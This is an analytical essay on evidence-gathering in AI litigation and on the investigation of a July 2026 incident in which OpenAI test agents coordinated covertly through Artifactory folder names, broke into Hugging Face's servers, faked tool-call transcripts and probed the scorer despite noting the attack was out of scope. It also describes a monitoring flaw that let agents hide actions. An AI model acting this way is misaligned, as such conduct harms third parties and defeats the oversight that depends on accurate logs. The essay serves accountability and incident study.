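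Requests must also be proportionate. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. The access factor should favour people who sue AI developers.

Litigants can also subpoena third parties, but judges protect them more. In September 2026, three groups of plaintiffs suing Meta over AI training sought evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic about how well the companies' models wrote literary text, how the companies had tried to license books, and what software they had used to download files. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Hixson denied all of these requests. He found no proven link between other companies' models and Meta's defence, held the licensing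 evidence irrelevant under an earlier ruling, and said the plaintiffs' expert could test the software without the companies' records. A litigant who wants to prove that a developer fell below the industry's normal safety practice would need similar evidence from its rivals, and would probably have to explain why public sources are not enough.

### Trade secrets and supervised inspection

Katyal warned that proprietary algorithms are hard to obtain in discovery, and the criminal cases over DNA software support this. In civil cases, trade secrecy more often affects the terms of access than whether access is granted. A judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may use it for. Under the strictest terms, only outside lawyers and approved experts may see it, not the client.

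Parties often agree to supervised inspection of source code and training data. In September 2024, OpenAI told Wang that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and proposed that the publishers' experts search it themselves in a "sandbox", a locked-down environment in one room in San Francisco. In their motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and that its engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine. When they reported the erasure in November 2024, they said they had no reason to think it was deliberate.

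Inspection leaves the searching to the requesting party, which knows less about the data than the party that holds it. It may still be the only option for material too sensitive to copy, but the terms should cover software, backups and guaranteed hours of access before anyone travels to the site.

### User privacy and the ChatGPT logs

The publishers originally asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI said this would cost too much and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

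On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she considered even unrelated conversations potentially relevant to the fair use defence. This makes sense, since working out how often ChatGPT copies articles also requires the conversations in which it doesn't. She relied on three privacy safeguards: limiting the sample to 20 million conversations out of tens of billions, removing identifying details, and a protective order.

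OpenAI objected that no court had settled whether a litigant could obtain a full sample that had not been filtered for relevance. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) argued that a music publishers' case against Anthropic was no precedent, because Anthropic had volunteered five million prompt-output pairs. Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. He held that users who voluntarily give their conversations to a company have a weaker privacy interest in them than people whose phones the government has tapped.

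The safeguards nearly made the logs unusable as evidence. In December 2025 OpenAI produced them with more than 19 billion redactions, applied by an AI tool. Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, which works out to an average of over 1,200 redactions per log, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended. A judge could avoid this problem by having both sides check the redactions on a few thousand logs before the full set is produced.

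In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs are central to the publishers' allegations. The publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had a set of 78 million conversations, already stripped of personal details, and had built tools to search its logs for their articles. OpenAI nevertheless told the court in 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers first saw the project's name, Giraffe, in a list of search terms attached to an email.

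*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search its logs. Its 2025 statement may be defensible if read narrowly, because the publishers had asked for a search of all surviving logs, and the smaller set of 78 million is less than 1% of the tens of billions that survived. But this explains much less convincingly why OpenAI didn't mention the smaller set while the court spent months working out how to create a sample. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the set had been on the publishers' inspection machine since April 2025. If so, nobody had told the publishers what it was. Litigants should ask early for every search or analysis a company has already run on its own logs, and for the tools it used.

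OpenAI now relies on the 20 million logs for its defence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs among them. That rate is low, at 1.2 per million, but it would still produce about 12,000 verbatim outputs in every ten billion conversations. The count is also weak evidence of how often ChatGPT closely paraphrases articles or summarizes those it looks up while answering.

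The publishers argue that OpenAI distorted the sample by replacing logs it had deleted or failed to process. Their motion puts these replacements at 10% of the sample, but the two figures it gives, "over a million" and 731,402, add up to closer to 9%. If the missing logs resembled the rest, about two of the 24 outputs would have been among them, so the replacements matter only if the missing logs were different. They could well have been, since someone using ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation.

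### Private journals and privileged investigations

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, shows that discovery can reach an executive's private journal. Musk, a co-founder, alleged that OpenAI's leaders broke their promise to run it as a nonprofit, and his lawyers obtained the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. In a 2017 entry, Brockman wrote that a commitment to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if they converted it three months later. OpenAI said that Musk's side took the entries out of context. The judge cited the journal in January 2026 when she let the case go to a jury. Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to give parts of the journal to the publishers and authors in the copyright litigation.

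Musk's lawyers also questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo he had written for its independent directors in 2023. The memo accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. It is evidence of what Sutskever told the directors, but doesn't by itself prove the accusation.

After a serious incident, companies often have lawyers run the internal investigation. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a litigant can ask an engineer what she saw the AI agent do but can't make her reveal what she told the company's lawyer.

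*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, says that involving outside counsel may help strengthen privilege claims over an investigation. The best guidance on how courts treat such claims comes from data breach cases. After Capital One lost customer data in 2019, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report, even though lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. The retailer Target ran two investigations after its own breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers, and a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material.

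An AI developer that routinely reviews every safety incident will struggle to claim privilege over those reviews. Litigants should request them by name, along with the company's written incident procedure. A company also can't safely publish only the favourable parts of an investigation. If it intentionally discloses privileged material, a federal court can order it to disclose more on the same subject where fairness requires.

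Privilege remains a serious obstacle, because the lawyers' version may be the frankest account of what went wrong. In the copyright litigation, the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI produce, or at least list, any analyses of copied text it had done after they sued. She refused but left them free to ask again.

### The duty to keep records that delete themselves

A company's duty to preserve records starts when it should expect a lawsuit or investigation, which may be long before either begins. A developer should expect one as soon as it discovers that its agents have broken into another company's servers. It then has to issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to stop routine deletion of anything relevant, and make sure that people and systems comply.

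Preserving records is difficult when deletion is the default. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. In May 2025 Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order made it keep conversations users had asked it to erase. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered on 9 October, ended the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. The publishers say OpenAI also destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models.

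The publishers say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs and made them unsearchable. Unlike deleted logs, compressed logs can be restored at a cost, as OpenAI showed when it drew the sample. Both sides would have saved money if they had agreed in early 2024 to set aside a random selection of logs each month before compression. The same approach would work for agent logs, except that the developer should keep every log from an agent involved in an incident.

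Keeping a superseded model is cheap. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which costs well under $100 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. But the weights alone may not be enough to reproduce what happened, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it could use, its safety filters and the software that ran it. A litigation hold should therefore cover the versions of all of these that were in use at the time.

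Courts have already dealt with disappearing messages at Google, an AI developer. By default, Google automatically deleted employees' chats after 24 hours, and it left staff to turn this off when a lawsuit required them to keep messages. In an antitrust case brought by Epic Games, a judge found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep relevant chats out of the litigation, and the jury was allowed to infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. In the US government's case over Google's search business, another judge criticised the same practice but imposed no sanction.

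Copies of a message can survive after the sender deletes it. Sutskever testified that he had sent his memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, yet Musk's lawyers had a copy when they questioned him. Investigators may find copies by asking about other recipients, phone backups and screenshots. Disappearing messages are also part of the dispute over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals.

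### Sanctions for lost records

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only if a party had a duty to keep electronic records, lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The most severe sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavorable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

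Suppose an AI agent breaks into a warehouse company's computers on 1 March and wipes its stock records. The developer deletes agent logs after 30 days, so it deletes the log of the break-in on 31 March.

| How the log was lost | Duty to keep it on 31 March? | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine: nobody connects the wipe with the agent until May | No | Nothing under Rule 37(e) |
| Negligence: the warehouse's lawyer writes on 10 March, and the developer orders a hold but forgets one server | Yes | Cure the harm, but not tell the jury to presume that the log was damaging |
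| On purpose: after the letter arrives, a manager tells staff to let the log expire before anyone asks for it | Yes | Tell the jury to presume that the log was damaging, or enter judgment for the warehouse |

In the routine case, the answer changes if the developer's own monitoring flagged the break-in on 2 March, because the developer should then have expected a claim even though the warehouse knew nothing.

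In the negligence case, the judge might let the warehouse tell the jury how the log disappeared and stop the developer from claiming that the log would have cleared it. The warehouse would still have to prove its case from its own server records and witnesses. If the developer's cloud provider had kept a copy of the log, the warehouse could get that copy and Rule 37(e) wouldn't apply.

Companies rarely leave a message as clear as the manager's, so judges usually infer intent from circumstances, such as a company saving the logs that help it and deleting the rest. The federal appeals court that covers New York held in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that a preponderance of the evidence is enough to prove intent, while some other courts have required clear and convincing evidence.

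A preservation order makes sanctions easier to get. If the judge had ordered the developer on 25 March to keep the log, the warehouse could seek sanctions under Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying court orders and doesn't require intent. A judge can treat a disputed fact as proven even if the breach was careless. A litigant who learns that a company deletes logs by default should therefore ask for an order immediately. The publishers didn't ask for one until January 2025, a year after they first wrote to OpenAI about preservation.

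The publishers' motion of July 2026 relies on both rules. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs, find that ChatGPT copied their work substantially and systematically, tell the jury about that finding, and award them their costs. OpenAI denies breaching the order. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the motion an "end run around proving their case". There was no reported ruling by mid-November.

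The strongest part of the motion concerns deletions after May 2025. The publishers say that over a million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared while the order was in force, and Wang said in February 2026 that whether OpenAI had complied was still an open question. The evidence of intent is weaker, since users' deletion requests gave OpenAI another reason to delete conversations. A finding of systematic copying would also do much more than make up for the loss of about 5% of a sample. Awarding costs and letting the jury hear about the deletions seem much easier to justify.

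Rule 37 applies only in federal courts. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is in a state court, where judges have their own sanctions for lost evidence. A company that lost data through routine operations in good faith has some protection from those sanctions.

### Sealing and settlements

Much of what litigants discover never becomes public, because the parties exchange documents privately and the public generally has no right to see them until someone files them with the court. That right is strongest for documents a judge needs to decide the case. This is why a batch of internal messages came out in September 2026, when the publishers asked Stein to rule in their favour. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports that the messages included one from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describing an "existential threat" to publishers from OpenAI's products. Microsoft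 said that similar warnings in one employee's memos were his personal views, according to Yeni Şafak's *Microsoft staff warned of 'astonishing theft' in OpenAI training*.

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'* notes that many of the underlying documents stayed sealed or redacted at the companies' request. The public version of the sanctions motion blacks out much of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders can read the accusation that he contradicted OpenAI's earlier statements but can't check it against most of what he said.

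Protective orders can also keep evidence from regulators. In *Martindell v. ITT* (1979), the same New York appeals court refused to let federal prosecutors have depositions that witnesses had given under a protective order, because the government hadn't shown a compelling need. An agency can still use its own powers to demand the company's original documents. But it may never learn which ones matter, and it would have to question the witnesses again after they have had time to prepare. Lawyers could prevent this by adding a clause to the protective order that lets either side give regulators evidence of danger. Companies will resist such a clause, and a plaintiff who mainly wants money has little reason to insist on it.

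A settlement can keep evidence from becoming public. Class settlements are partly public because a judge has to approve them. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books won final approval in July 2026, pays about $3,000 per work and covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025. An individual settlement usually doesn't need a judge's approval, and it can require the claimant to keep the terms secret and return or destroy the documents.

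In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits by families who said that chatbots had harmed their children. One plaintiff was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. Her case had survived a motion to dismiss, but the settlement ended it before a trial could make the companies' internal records public, and the parties didn't publish the terms. A family may have excellent reasons to settle, but other families and regulators then lose evidence that someone has already paid to find.

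Confidentiality clauses in settlements don't block a subpoena, so regulators should read the dockets of settled cases and ask the former parties what records they have kept. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act goes further than most states' laws. It forbids courts to conceal a "public hazard" and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The Act covers products that have caused injury and are likely to do so again, and a court could plausibly apply it to a chatbot.

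## Reconstructing an incident from logs and interviews

To work out what happened in an AI incident, investigators usually secure the logs and the model, build a timeline, find out what instructions the system had and what it could access, test possible explanations and interview staff, then publish the results. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented example so far.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them began communicating through Artifactory, a shared internal store of software packages,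 by creating folders whose names were messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI says that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

### Who investigated, and on whose terms

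According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face examined its own systems with help from outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face's server records are the main evidence about the attack that didn't come from OpenAI. OpenAI investigated its agents and brought in CrowdStrike, a security company. OpenAI says it retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, so it may claim privilege over CrowdStrike's work.

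Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days on site at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They used the models to analyse the logs, so this is a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would be. A more serious conflict is that METR's work depends on good relations with developers, as METR acknowledges. METR says it was aware while drafting that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgment calls. It stands by its conclusions.

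OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion reached, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI was investigating competently. A regulator would probably care most about these subjects, because they concern the company's conduct as well as the agents'.

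### Securing the logs and the model

The most urgent records to secure are those the AI system could alter. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages. It thought they were unlikely to have changed the board materially, but couldn't rule it out.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts that METR reviewed contain tool calls that the agents had faked. The agents had taken over part of the system that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while the computer executed another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful fake would be harder to spot. Developers should therefore record agents' actions with a separate system that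 the agents cannot access, and investigators should compare transcripts with network and server logs.

OpenAI told METR that switching to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July had erased everything on an earlier message board. But OpenAI says in its technical report that it took the old copy offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". If it did, the earliest messages may still exist, and investigators should name that storage in a subpoena.

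By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack and locked down its weights. It found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. These steps were sensible for safety, and they also preserve evidence as long as nobody deletes the weights.

### Checking that the records are complete

METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, it took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the agents that wrote only three of them. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By then, METR had visited twice and written two reports.

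OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for the message board's address. METR repeated the test on the larger set and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. It attributed six more to agents in the set and could not attribute the last one.

Other investigators can use this test whenever they have two sets of records that ought to match, but it has limits. One miss in 100 is compatible with about 5% of the messages coming from agents outside the set, so METR's claim that the set accounts for "well over 95%" of the board's activity is slightly too strong. The search also couldn't find agents that used only other channels, and both sets of records came from OpenAI.

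On 3 August, METR proposed collecting a broader set of data. OpenAI said that assembling it would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the existing data, but provided most of what METR wanted less than two weeks later. The larger set changed the findings, because METR learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully faked tool calls. An investigator with a fixed deadline and no power to insist on more data would have published a worse report.

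### Building a timeline

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR used the times that happened to appear in what an agent saw, for instance in a reply from a website, to estimate the times in between. When it hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the median error was 12 seconds. Errors were much larger where known times were sparse, up to about nine hours.

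For events outside the agreed period, outsiders have little besides OpenAI's account. OpenAI says agents were leaving each other notes in Artifactory in May, and that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed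 or failed to act on.

Records from the victim, Hugging Face, helped OpenAI identify its own agents. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face also had OpenAI's Artifactory address in its evidence.

The two reports of 26 August don't always match. METR writes that an agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says an agent found 14. Both could be true if METR and OpenAI counted different things, but METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

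### What the agents were told and could reach

Under its instructions, each agent was to use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if it did anything else. FTC chairman Ferguson's claim that the systems followed instructions doesn't fit these records well, unless he meant the assignments that agents gave each other. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted those assignments. METR wasn't allowed to investigate this.

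An agent's log shows what it tried to reach, which may be much less than it could have reached. To learn what it could have reached, investigators need the configuration of the test environment, including permissions, credentials and network rules. Many of OpenAI's workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so other agents could also exploit a weakness that one agent found.

### Written reasoning and motive

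Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR had the raw text, which is useful evidence of what information an agent had taken into account. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others noted that the attack was outside their task. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none led to an alert. These passages make it hard to argue that the agents simply misunderstood the limits of the test.

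The agents' reasoning is much weaker evidence of why they attacked. A model can produce an explanation that leaves out what influenced it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models questions with a hint to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. The agents' reasoning was also terse. One mentioned a "service patch", which might mean a person fixing the flaw or something else.

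METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), had said they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. An AI classifier labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

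The agents' conduct is better evidence for METR's view. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flags, so they had little need to steal answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags they had obtained improperly. But OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

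METR also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text that a model processes). It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol had lied but couldn't rule it out. A developer's model is a poor choice for investigating that developer's own incident, though sending such sensitive logs to a competitor's model would be difficult.

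### Testing explanations by replay

The best way to test an explanation is to run the model again under changed conditions. A model behaves differently from run to run, so investigators need many runs and can compare only how often a behavior occurs. They could give 200 agents impossible tasks and another 200 solvable ones, with everything else the same. If far more of the first group looked for a way out of the sandbox, impossible tasks would be a likely cause.

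ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. METR thinks this drove the cheating, but it can't be the whole explanation. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and distributed the tasks evenly, at least 6,000 got impossible tasks, yet only about 1,200 used the main board. The others may have given up, never noticed the board or stopped earlier.

METR couldn't run such experiments on the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Replay carries a risk because the model has already escaped from one sandbox. But OpenAI could allow replay later in a better-isolated environment, and the European Commission could request it under Article 92.

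### Interviewing staff

Investigators would have to ask on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June and managers why they judged it safe to resume on 7 July, then compare the answers with messages from the time. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board in early July. Investigators could test this by asking the team members who noticed the board in May whom they told.

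METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mostly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The decisions of managers and on-call staff were outside METR's scope. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. People are more candid when their manager isn't listening, and the dismissal of a researcher who had worked with METR may have made others more cautious.

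It is better to interview people separately and early, and to ask what they remember before showing them a timeline. A witness who has already read the company's report may repeat it in good faith.

### How far the conclusions rest on OpenAI's records

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Records from both companies | Strong: the stolen credentials and an outside storage account matched |
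| About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI's copy of the board and the transcripts | METR's sampling test, which used only OpenAI's data |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | AI classification of the transcripts | Little: Hugging Face could see the intrusions, but probably not how many agents were behind them |
| The agents mainly wanted information about the scorer | Written reasoning and the messages on the board | The agents' conduct fits, but nobody outside OpenAI could replay the main model |
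| OpenAI's staff missed earlier warnings | OpenAI's own account | None published, though the account counts against OpenAI's interest |

### Publication and redaction

OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the scope and conditions of its work in general terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also cut some figures and technical details. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but including the statement is still much better than leaving it out.

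OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR corrected errors and changed the emphasis and tone in places. Publishing the company's comments beside the final report would let readers see which changes it asked for. Corrections should be visible too. Dubach notes that OpenAI updated its first public account as it learned more, and argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting.

### Legal duties to report

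| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
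| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours |

SB 53 might not have required a report about the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. No one has reported anything on that scale. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. ExploitGym is designed to test hacking skill rather than provoke deception, so the faked tool calls might count. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue in good faith that they were small experiments aimed at a scorer.

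If SB 53 did apply, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. The deadline would have been 3 August if discovery means the alert on 19 July, or 20 July if it means the discovery of the Artifactory break-in on 5 July. OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, within 15 days of the alert. A report to the state would have gone confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, which from 2027 must publish an annual summary without company names. A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

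The Code of Practice gives signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the company learns that its model was involved. If it learned this on 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. The AI Act itself defines a serious incident in terms of harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, so a company might dispute whether the definition covers a break-in that stole data and source code.

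The White House's Super Intelligence Force requires incident reporting, but Congress has not passed a law that sets a deadline for reports or a fine for failing to make them. A developer that failed to report would probably worry more about losing government contracts. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give material such as code and weights to a Department of Energy testing programme on request, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

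None of these duties helps much if a company fails to recognise an incident. The Decoder reported in July that METR had urged developers to systematically log all cases of agent misbehaviour and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. A regulator could then check the log for events that the company should have reported.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have had to accept restrictive terms to get access. In March, METR (2026) described testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some METR staff could read even a redacted version. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR says it challenged redactions only when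 they seemed important enough, left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

After the attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

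On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Newer evaluators have fewer rights, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

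Because privileged material is excluded, METR might be able to read the raw logs after a serious incident but not the company's analysis of them. It would be worth agreeing in advance that METR can read factual timelines and the notes of the engineers who first respond, whoever commissions them.

OpenAI's early pilot was stricter. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic they examined was eligible for monitoring, CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*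 reports. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary with redactions that the researchers weren't free to disclose. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and stresses in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that access depends on "what each evaluation needs". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz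 (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. He seems right, because access that depends on each project is narrower than an employee's, and an evaluator may not know in advance which records it will need.

There is still no agreed standard for reconstructing an incident from logs and interviews. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define "appropriate".

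### Contracted access and accident investigation

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or ask them to leave. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, is a closer model for incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

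By law, the NTSB can enter an accident site, inspect related records and facilities, and subpoena documents and witnesses. Aircraft operators must report accidents immediately and preserve wreckage and recordings until the NTSB takes custody. The NTSB sets the scope of the investigation and decides what to publish, although the law restricts the release of some material, such as cockpit recordings. Its safety recommendations aren't binding.

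The NTSB gets technical expertise by making companies parties to its investigations. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, supplies engineers who help examine the wreckage and interpret the data. They work under the NTSB's direction, and companies can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. Parties can propose findings in writing, but they don't take part in the final analysis and may not release investigative information without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash after the company publicly released information about it. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about an investigation for a similar reason.

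An agency like the NTSB could have required OpenAI's engineers to explain the Artifactory logs without letting OpenAI exclude its own safeguards from the inquiry. It could also have questioned the staff who let the run continue in June. But METR was inside OpenAI nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack, and its researchers already knew how to read agent transcripts. A new agency would need years to hire comparable people, and the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation.

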